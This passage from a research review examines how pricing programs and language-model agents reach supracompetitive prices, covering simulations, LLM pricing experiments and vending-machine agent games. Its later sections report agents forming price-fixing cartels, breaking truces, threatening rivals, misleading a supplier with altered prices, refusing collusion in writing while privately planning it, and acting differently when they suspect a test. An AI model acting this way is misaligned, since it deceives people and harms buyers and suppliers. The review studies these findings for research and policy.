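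Den Boer and colleagues' two-price market can illustrate why. If both programs always switch prices together, each earns a profit of 0.34 at the high price and 0.22 at the low one, so the high price appears more profitable. Neither program observes the 0.37 it could earn by undercutting the other. If each instead picked its price by a separate coin toss, the low price would earn 0.30 on average and the high price 0.23, and both programs would learn to charge the low one.

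Klein points to an older simulation in which sellers' experiments also became correlated. Minor changes to the profit formula broke the pattern there, and he suspects they might break it with UCB too.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza trace a related effect to the learning rule itself. Their programs have no memory of past prices, so they cannot retaliate. But each program's profit depends on both sellers' prices, so errors in the two programs' estimates become correlated. This correlation, which Banchio and Mantegazza call *spontaneous coupling*, keeps prices high.

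John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes changed what the programs learn from each round. An ordinary Q-learning program updates only the entry for the price it charged. Their programs, which maximized only immediate profit, also updated the entries for all the other prices, using the profit each would have earned. Prices fell to the competitive level. Den Boer and colleagues take this as a sign that slightly more intelligent programs would compete. But a seller can calculate those profits only if it knows its rival's price and how demand responds, and many sellers do not.

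Calvano and Calzolari replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the important difference was how the programs explored. A program can explore without any random trials if its table starts with entries that are far too high. Every price it tries then does worse than the table predicted, so it moves on to another. They call this mechanical exploration and accept that the high prices it produces can be spurious. But they maintain that programs that explore randomly and correct one entry at a time learn genuine collusion. They rely partly on the forced-deviation test, so the findings of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso weaken their case. The evidence that high prices depend on δ and on memory is separate and harder to dismiss.

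### A tournament of seven programs

All of these results come from one or two kinds of program playing against copies of themselves. In October 2026, Bichler and colleagues published a simulated tournament in which each of seven standard learning programs played against itself and each of the others. The programs acted as two sellers of identical goods. Each of the 28 pairings had ten runs of up to 10 million rounds.

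Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. The exception paired PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, with a program that predicts its rival's next price from recent ones and picks the best reply. In that pairing, prices stayed 46% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. The other two pairings that did not reach competitive prices both involved UCB. Prices stayed 25% of the way up when UCB faced PPO and 93% when it faced itself, which fits Hansen, Misra and Pai's finding that UCB sellers unintentionally synchronize their experiments.

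How quickly prices became competitive depended on what the programs could calculate. When both programs in a pair used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned, prices became competitive within 10,000 rounds, a little over a year at one change an hour. When only one did so, the median was 50,000 rounds. Pairs in which neither did were the slowest, and some needed millions of rounds, so buyers could pay high prices for decades without any collusion.

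The tournament shows that designing a program to maximize long-term profit is not enough to produce collusion. PPO, like Q-learning, is designed this way, yet it usually reached competitive prices, and Bichler and colleagues report that it also moved towards the Nash price when the goods differed. These results do not overturn the 2020 experiment, because Q-learning was not among the tournament's seven programs and identical goods give sellers a much stronger incentive to undercut.

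### From simulations to markets

Together, these experiments show that programs can arrive at supracompetitive prices without instructions to collude and without communicating. They also let researchers separate causes in ways that are not possible with sellers in a real market. Researchers can erase a program's memory, force it to change its price or give it a new rival, and then see whether prices stay high.

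The simulations cannot show how often real markets behave this way. The average index of 0.85 comes from running one invented market 1,000 times with the same pair of programs. In the tournament, prices in a single market ranged from near cost to near the maximum depending on which programs were playing. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is particularly common in commercial pricing, and Klein thinks it unlikely that any firm relies on it alone. Calvano and Calzolari chose it partly because it is simple and popular with computer scientists, and they acknowledge that little is known about the software firms use. They also left out lasting changes in a single firm's costs or demand. With such changes, a rival's price cut could be an attempt to take customers or a response to cheaper supplies, and a program would have to distinguish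 the two before it could sensibly retaliate.

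## Experiments with language models that set prices

A seller can start using a language model for pricing right away because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text, whereas Q-learning needs long training at real prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that language models can work in many markets from written instructions alone, which makes them plausible candidates for real pricing.

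A language model's goal and memory are also text, instead of a formula and a table of numbers. The model receives its goal in a *prompt*, a written instruction such as "maximize profit in the long run", which it has to interpret. It retains nothing between rounds, so the software that runs it must supply recent prices and profits each time, usually with notes the model wrote in the previous round.

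### Two GPT-4 sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report what they claim were the first experiments on autonomous collusion between language models that set prices. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 in Calvano and Calzolari's two-seller market, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each round, each seller's copy of the model received its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its notes. It then wrote its reasoning, new notes and a price. The copies could not exchange messages and were not told the demand formula or that the rival was software. Each run lasted 300 rounds, or less than two weeks at one price change an hour.

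Fish and her co-authors first tested five models as monopolists, because a model that cannot price well alone is of little use against a rival. GPT-4 was the only model to find the monopoly price, and it did so in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs, once objecting that detailed pricing advice could take advantage of consumers. When the researchers erased GPT-4's notes after every round, it found the monopoly price in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with 12 of 12 when it kept them.

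The main experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs for each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and gave the model instructions to explore many pricing strategies. The first, the profit wording, also ruled out actions "which undermine profitability". The second, the sales wording, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". A manager could write either prompt without thinking about collusion.

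Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. With the sales wording, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the collusion index, calculated from the sellers' profits, was about 0.55. With the profit wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Models given the profit wording consistently agreed, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the gap cannot be explained by the fact that only the sales wording states this.

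The latest version of the study, from August 2026, repeats the profit wording with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Across 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The average profit index was only 0.43. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every round would have reached about 0.89, so some prices must have been very uneven. Fish and colleagues also report finding supracompetitive pricing, to varying degrees, in follow-up work with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

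### Worries about price wars

GPT-4's notes suggest that it kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of about 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were about avoiding one. Of those 221, 60% came from runs with the profit wording. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set its price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by nearly the same amount.

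This is good evidence that the notes affect the price, but the effect is small, less than a tenth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. The test also erased everything in the notes, not just the concern about price wars. That concern therefore explains at most part of the result.

The evidence of actual retaliation is weaker. When a rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous round, a seller charged about 1 cent less with the profit wording and about a fifth of a cent less with the sales wording. Responses this small would hardly make a price cut unprofitable, although these are averages and reactions to large cuts may have been stronger.

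Fish and her co-authors also tried to make the sellers less patient. They changed the sales wording to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price stayed at 1.69. In theory, such a mild instruction should have little effect, because two sellers in this market can sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor as low as 0.39.

### Sellers that divide up products

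Language models can also avoid competing by selling different products. Lin and colleagues (2024) gave two firms the same two products to sell, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The firms ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and chose how much of each product to supply. According to Lee's account of the experiment, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply, without exchanging any messages.

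Some specialization would happen under ordinary competition too, because the cheaper producer normally sells more. But complete withdrawal leaves the buyers of each product with one seller, and a screen for suspiciously similar prices would not detect this.

### Four models in mixed markets

Both experiments used models from a single developer, but real competitors may well buy from different developers. Lee's experiment, published in October 2026, put the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) into the four-seller market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, and the prompt was a shortened version of the profit wording. They saw the last 20 rounds and their own notes, and could not communicate.

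Lee tested four models in 11 market compositions: four with four copies of one model, six with two copies each of two models, and one with all four models. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
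| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

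The models' results differed widely even though they had the same instruction. Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist and Gemini sellers 72%, compared with 24% for DeepSeek and none for GPT. Much of the difference came from the first few rounds. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stayed level after that. In half of the DeepSeek-only runs, the sellers undercut each other a cent at a time until prices were near the Nash level.

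Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were paired mattered more than whether the market was mixed. Gemini and DeepSeek together reached 0.73, well above the 0.48 average of their separate results, because Gemini's high opening price led the market to settle at a higher price. The market with all four models was much more competitive, and half of its runs ended near the Nash price.

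The results of these comparisons are less certain than the differences between models. Lee made seven comparisons, and after he corrected for that number, only the result for the four-model market remained statistically significant, and only on one of two tests. The effect of pairing Gemini with GPT changed direction between the first ten runs and the second ten.

Gemini raised prices but earned less from this than its partners did. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87 and the Gemini sellers 0.59. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee compares this to price leadership among ordinary firms, in which the leader keeps the price up while its followers charge slightly less and take more of the sales. Fish and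 colleagues had found something similar when they gave two GPT-4 sellers different prompts. The seller whose prompt had the profit wording charged more and earned less.

In Lee's data, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut after round 30 lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek. These low rates make it doubtful that all these high prices are collusion in Harrington's sense, which requires that undercutting lead to worse treatment later. Many of the high prices may have lasted because the sellers had stopped experimenting. However, most of the price cuts could have been small, and sellers might have responded more firmly to a large one.

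### Prices above the monopoly level

The GPT-only markets had the highest average price in the experiment and the lowest profits. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices gradually rose to between 2.80 and 3.20. At these prices, at least 86% of potential buyers purchase nothing, and each seller earns between 0.02 and 0.06 a round, less than the 0.08 it would earn under competition. In two other runs, prices fell below cost. In the other four, profits ended near the monopoly level.

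Lee traces the drift to the models' plans, which contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices and adjust if the gap became too large. If every seller follows such a rule, nothing ties the market to any particular price. One seller changes its price a little, the others follow, and the next change starts from the new price. The Amazon sellers' repricers formed a similar feedback loop, except that their fixed multiples pushed the price up on every cycle. It is less clear why the GPT sellers' prices drifted up so much more often than down.

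This result is closer to an unworkable output than to collusion, because the GPT sellers gave up an immediate gain without protecting a larger one. If all four charge 3.00, a seller that cuts its price to 1.80 raises its profit from 0.03 to 0.54. Each seller's regret at 3.00 is about 0.51 a round, more than three times its regret at the monopoly price. An owner who looked at the accounts would have good reason to intervene.

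Some Gemini sellers made the same mistake without drifting. In 4 of the 20 Gemini-only runs, every seller kept its opening price of 3.00. The models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although they were earning less than half of the competitive profit. A monitor that relied on the models' descriptions would have classified this as successful collusion.

An index based on profit alone makes the opposite error. The GPT-only markets had an index of −0.15, and the markets shared by GPT and DeepSeek had one of −0.11, which makes them look equally competitive. But average prices were 2.62 in the first case and 1.55 in the second. Lee also calculated how much buyers gained from their purchases, on a scale from 0 at the monopoly price to 1 at the Nash price. The GPT-only markets scored −0.11, so buyers did worse than under a monopoly, while the GPT and DeepSeek markets scored 0.91.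 (Even this average combines different outcomes, since nine of the GPT and DeepSeek runs ended near the Nash price and four near the monopoly profit.)

Measuring only prices can be just as misleading. In an early 2026 study of pairs of sellers, Keppo and colleagues report that two patient sellers using GPT-5-mini charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 22% for their main model. The GPT-5-mini price was 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. By the demand formula, two sellers at 2.31 would capture only about 14% of the extra monopoly profit, even though their higher markup looks like stronger collusion.

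When Keppo and colleagues made one of the two GPT-5-mini sellers impatient, the average price fell to 2.00. If both sellers charged 2.00, they would capture about 97% of the extra profit, so the change probably made them much better at exploiting their customers, although Keppo and colleagues count it as weaker collusion.

### The same model installed differently

In an October 2026 study, Bichler and colleagues show that how a firm connects a model to its market can determine whether prices are high. They compared two setups in a market with two sellers of identical goods.

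The first setup follows Fish and her co-authors. Each model receives the raw history of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and sets one price per round. Pairs of these models kept prices above the competitive level, even though either could have won the whole market by undercutting the other by a cent.

In the second setup, the model sees a summary of past results and assigns a probability to each possible price. Ordinary software then draws prices from this distribution for 25 rounds. A firm might prefer this because it needs far fewer calls to an expensive model. When two of these sellers competed, their prices moved towards the competitive price.

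Bichler and his co-authors attribute the difference to what each installation makes easy for the model. With a raw price history, the model can see that both sellers charged the same high price yesterday and simply charge it again. With a summary, its task is closer to searching for recently profitable prices. It gives high prices that lost sales a lower probability next time, and it rarely tries much higher ones. A simple program built on this rule behaved much like the language model, which supports the explanation. But the two installations differ in several ways, so the comparison alone cannot establish whether the summary, the probabilities or the 25-round interval matters most.

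Prices were less stable when the two sellers were set up differently. One seller saw the raw history and chose single prices, while the other saw only summaries, without its rival's prices, and updated its probabilities every round. The first seller set a high price, and the second learned to stay just below it. The first seller sometimes cut its price briefly to win some sales, or returned to the highest price allowed. Prices never settled, but they could stay above cost throughout.

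The competitive installation was still profitable against ordinary learning programs, because the language model undercut them while they slowly learned to compete. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that could calculate what every other price would have earned. A firm might therefore adopt a language model for reasons unrelated to collusion, and its prices would depend partly on which programs its rivals used.

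These findings affect how far the other pricing experiments generalize. In their standard set-ups, Fish, Lee and Keppo all gave their models a history of rivals' prices and asked for one price per round, which are the conditions under which Bichler found high prices.

### Which differences between sellers matter

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between sellers disrupt collusion. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons in text before it answers. They used the two-seller market and changed one feature at a time, running each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

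Each seller's prompt included its discount factor, δ. Patient sellers had a δ of 0.95, and impatient sellers had a δ of 0, meaning the impatient ones should care only about the current round.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
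| Large model and small model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learning, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learning, learning off | 1.51 | 2% |

(The pairs with Q-learning never settled, so their figures are the lower of the two prices in round 1,000, averaged over the runs.)

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile because most of these differences lowered prices. A difference in size was the exception. A 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 14-billion-parameter model took more than twice as long to settle as two large models did, but the pair ended at nearly the same price.

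They also found that collusion weakened as sellers were added, but they measured every price increase from 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The increases in larger markets are considerably bigger when measured from those markets' own, lower Nash prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Above 1.47, as reported | Above the correct Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
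| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Adding sellers made it harder to settle on a price but did not restore competitive prices within 1,000 rounds. In markets with three sellers, the average price was the full monopoly price, and four sellers raised prices by about the same percentage as two. Markets with five sellers had not settled by the final round, but even the lowest price in that round averaged 15% above the competitive level.

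Lee's finding that variety does not reliably lower prices seems to contradict the claim that collusion is fragile, partly because the two studies use different baselines. Keppo compares a mixed pair with two patient sellers, the more collusive of the two matched pairs. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the single-model markets. By Lee's method, mixing patience levels hardly has an effect, because the mixed pair's price of 1.62 is very close to 1.64, the average for the matched pairs (1.80 and 1.47). By Keppo's method, mixing Claude and DeepSeek would clearly disrupt collusion, because the mixed market's index of 0.33 is far below the Claude-only market's 0.79.

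The studies also varied different things. Keppo's experiment removed conditions that collusion needs in theory, such as concern for future profit or the ability to see the rival's prices. Lee's sellers all had the same goal and information, and only the model changed. Keppo's closest test to this paired models of different sizes, and its result agreed with Lee's. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee summarizes, likewise found that in a version of Lin's two-product market, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as matching pairs.

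It is also unclear whether differences between the sellers caused some of Keppo's results. The experiments included no pair in which both sellers lacked each other's past prices, so the lower prices may have come from the missing data rather than from the sellers' unequal access to it. The failure with Q-learning may reflect that method's known weakness against unfamiliar partners. A policy of encouraging firms to buy from different vendors therefore has little support so far. Limiting what sellers can see of each other's prices has somewhat more support, although the evidence comes from ten runs with one model and five with another.

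### How far the experiments resemble real markets

Lee's models were the cheapest that each developer offered, and Keppo's main model was small enough to run on local computers. GPT-5.2 was more capable, but Fish and her co-authors tested it only against itself and with a single wording. More capable models might detect that a price of 3.00 is losing them customers. They might also be better at sustaining a profitable price, so buyers could end up better or worse off. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as developers release new ones.

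These studies use invented demand, and most calculate it using the same formula and numbers. Calvano and Calzolari published both in 2020, so they may be in a model's training data, and the model could in principle recall the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 3.2 or 10 in two-thirds of their main runs, which makes simple recall less useful. Keppo and colleagues do not claim to know whether their models reached high prices by reasoning or by recalling them from training data.

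No market had more than five sellers, and no new seller could enter. In a real market, prices at two or three times the cost would attract competitors. The simulated buyers had no memory and could not complain. A GPT seller could overcharge for 200 rounds and get its customers back as soon as it lowered its price, whereas real customers might have found another supplier or posted a picture of the price online. No one at the simulated firms looked at the results during a run.

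Prices were also the sellers' only means of influencing each other. Real business software can often send messages too. Fish and colleagues point to a simulated vending business in which language models colluded through other channels when they had them.

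## Experiments with agents that run a business and can communicate

In the pricing experiments, a language model made one decision per round, and its rivals saw only the price. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools such as email and a bank account over many steps. An agent that runs a whole business sets prices, but it also buys stock, negotiates with suppliers, answers customers and can write to its competitors. Agents can therefore propose and agree on prices with each other, so their collusion can be explicit.

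The added realism makes the results harder to measure. In the four-seller market, anyone with the demand formula can calculate the Nash price and how far the sellers' prices are above it. This calculation is much harder for a business with many products, changing weather and suppliers who bargain. The evidence is therefore mostly the agents' messages to each other and how much money they had at the end.

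### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models, built a simulated vending-machine business with a single-player and a multi-player version. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent finds wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" when the year ends.

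The multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents may trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* described a game in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

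### A price floor of $2.15

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran six Arena games between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because they used human pseudonyms. They could also send complaints to a management address, which accepted messages but never triggered any intervention.

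GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first cartel, suggesting that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. The agents paid $1.50 for each one. As soon as the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the $2.14 price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to management about Opus 5 and asked for it to be fined or disqualified.

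The floor was fragile because matching a one-cent cut barely punished the machine that made it. If the three machines had been splitting 30 sales a day equally, each would have earned $6.50 a day at $2.15. A machine that took all 30 sales at $2.14 would have earned $19.20 that day, a gain of $12.70. If the others matched its price the next day, each would have earned $6.40, only ten cents less than before the cut, so the cheater would have needed 127 days at the lower price to lose its gain. Only the prospect of a real price war could have protected the floor. Buyers gained almost nothing from the breakdown at first, since a day later the two machines were still charging within a cent of the agreed price.

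Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of its proposals set minimum prices and others divided the products between the machines. It planned to break some of these promises when it made them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

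Another of Opus 5's schemes came closer to Harrington's definition of collusion than any price floor did, because it combined a reward with a punishment, both stated in writing. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 began selling goods wholesale to its rivals and offered them discounts only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them. If a rival refused, it threatened a price war.

Opus 5's July results came from two different tests. In the single-player test, it averaged $11,182, a record at the time, but had no competitors to collude with. In the Arena, it came second. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechFeed was relaying a headline that conflated the two tests by claiming Opus 5 colluded "to win" the simulation.

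### Differences between models

The tendency to collude varies widely between models, even between successive versions from one developer. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less than its predecessors. In June, Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 against Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Arena test | Games | Behaviour |
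|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 5 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel; Opus 4.8 accepted invitations; GPT-5.5 never accepted |
| July 2026 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game; GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first |
| September 2026 | 4 | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude |

Five games are very few, so Andon Labs also ran 24 games of other business simulations that it uses internally. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Part of the gap may also be due to Fable 5 sending roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Even after Andon Labs adjusted for email volume, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

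The September result is a sharper contrast, since Opus 5.5 considered collusion in its reasoning about thirty times, by Andon Labs' count, and rejected it every time. The comparison is imperfect because its two rivals were different from those Opus 5 had faced, and neither was running cartels.

Nor did the agents need cartels to make money. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games and averaged $10,530, ahead of Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, with $7,930. Together the three earned about half as much again as the July group, which had colluded repeatedly. (The September models were newer, and probably better at running a business, so this does not show that the July cartels lost money.)

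### An auction with a message channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an informal experiment posted online, tested thirteen models from 2025 in a much simpler market. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, took part in an eight-round auction. Each buyer submitted a bid and each seller an *ask*, the lowest price it would accept, without seeing the others' current offers. A matched buyer and seller then traded at the midpoint of their offers, so an ask of 70 and a bid of 93 gave a price of 81.50. A higher ask raised the price but risked leaving the seller without a buyer, so the sellers as a group gained if they all asked for more.

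Each agent had instructions to maximise its profit over the session. The instructions also described a message channel similar to WhatsApp, without suggesting a use for it, and gave agents the option to stay silent. Many sellers used the channel to propose minimum asks, and some arranged to take turns winning the best trades. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, GPT-4o in 23% and Grok 3 Beta in 19%.

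These percentages are weak evidence of high prices. They are based on a model's judgement of what agents wrote, and that model was also one of the thirteen contestants. They don't measure how much more buyers paid because of the messages. The scoring also counted some conduct that isn't a sellers' cartel. In a variant where sellers could not write to other sellers, Claude Opus 4 repeatedly agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, for a price of 52. The judge gave this 9 out of 10. Such an agreement may defeat the purpose of a sealed auction, but in most markets it is ordinary bargaining between a buyer and a seller.

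Models from every developer in the test explicitly proposed fixing prices within eight rounds. This shows that such proposals are not limited to Claude models or to vending machines.

### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents could message each other privately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that the wholesale price was 10 for everybody, so "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate which niches each seller would cover. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

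Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents. They could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, which may be right, but identical prices alone don't prove it, because fierce competition would produce them too. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the agents matched each other at 10.01 or at 20, and Anthropic does not report the prices. It also does not report the number of games or name the models, so the finding adds little to the more detailed experiments on pricing without communication.

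Anthropic's explanation is that agents that share a model and have similar instructions tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a computer game independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Sellers that all run on the same model may well come up with the same price, which could help them settle on one of the many high prices that the folk theorem allows.

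Conformity can also destroy cooperation. Anthropic had agents play a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does so. Although the agents could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. Similarity is not necessary for collusion either, since Vending-Bench Arena's cartels formed between models from rival developers.

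The same tendency can produce unworkable results. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run generated 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent was reasonably trying to get its own work done, but together they left almost no capacity for anyone. So many requests are obvious to anyone who checks the traffic, unlike a price that three sellers happen to share. Anthropic also found that agents with incompatible goals on a shared system often sabotaged one another's work, though some later negotiated a truce.

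### Instructions, penalties and games

The experiments differ from a real business in at least three ways that make collusion more likely, so an agent running a real business may be less likely to form a cartel.

One explanation for the collusion is the instruction. The agents were told to maximise profit, and Andon Labs' agents were told that only their bank balance would count. An agent that fixes prices under such a prompt is in one sense following its instructions. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same goal and refused to collude. The instruction seems to create pressure to behave badly, while the model's training seems to determine which kinds of bad behaviour result. Opus 5.5 refused to collude but still misled a supplier. It multiplied the prices it had actually paid one supplier by about 0.79 and presented the results to another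 as its previous distributor's prices.

The obvious next experiment is to add a rule against coordinating prices and see whether the agents obey it. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* lists this as future work. Until someone does it carefully, nobody can say whether a sentence in the prompt would prevent most of these cartels or just make the agents collude less openly.

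The lack of a penalty also matters. A company that fixes prices risks fines and lawsuits, but in the July Arena games the only authority was an inbox, and no action ever came from it. TechRepublic suggests that an agent in this position may learn that complaints and ethical limits make no difference to the outcome. Opus 5's treatment of customers fits this explanation, since it paid just $8.54 in refunds across the six games. It had also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors anyway. Knowing the law was evidently not enough to stop it when nobody enforced that law. But nobody enforced it against Opus 5.5 either, so the lack of enforcement may not fully explain Opus 5's behaviour.

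The third difference is that the experiment resembles a game, and the agents often noticed this. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers acknowledged that the July models knew they were in a simulation and that the results were closer to individual observations than to a firm basis for ranking models. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that fixes the price of simulated water may be playing the game, as people do when they bluff at poker, so its behavior may not show how it would act in a real business.

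This objection is serious, but it does not fit all the evidence. Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it proposed a cartel and considered that the deal might pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had regarded everything in the simulation as harmless, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do.

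Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, gives a different reply. He argues that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. An agent that mistook a real market for a test would behave there as it does in a game. The objection also applies to refusals. If agents collude more because they think nothing is at stake, others may refuse because they suspect that someone is grading their ethics. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals would then be no better a guide to real conduct than Opus 5's cartels. Real businesses have provided little evidence so far. A Claude model ran a shop in Anthropic's office lunchroom, but that experiment tested whether the model could do the job, and the shop lost money.

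### Broken agreements and written records

The three July models broke 14 truces between them, so an agreement between agents is a poor predictor of a lasting high price. A theoretical reason to expect this is that Vending-Bench has a known last day, which undermines any threat of future punishment. A real business has no such date, so its agents might keep their agreements longer, although they would also face more rivals and new entrants.

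A cartel formed by email is also much easier to prove than one that must be inferred from prices alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's offer named a price, a product and the reason for the deal. Anyone with access to the messages could find it, whether or not a court held the owner liable. But the record is useful only if someone keeps and reads it, and a single agent's year in Vending-Bench 2 contains 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

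The written record can also mislead. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which a competitor invited Fable 5 to join a cartel. Fable 5 replied, "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices," while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An investigator would not find that plan in the emails alone, which contain a firm refusal, or in the prices alone, which show only that the sellers charged the same amount.

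## Evidence from real markets

Researchers running a simulation know which program set each price and can run the same market again without it, but outsiders studying a real market usually see only the prices. From those, they might establish that prices rose, that pricing software caused the rise, and even that the software learned to collude without anyone designing it to. Only the last finding would confirm that real firms' programs behave as Calvano and Calzolari's did.

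### The problem of identifying adoption

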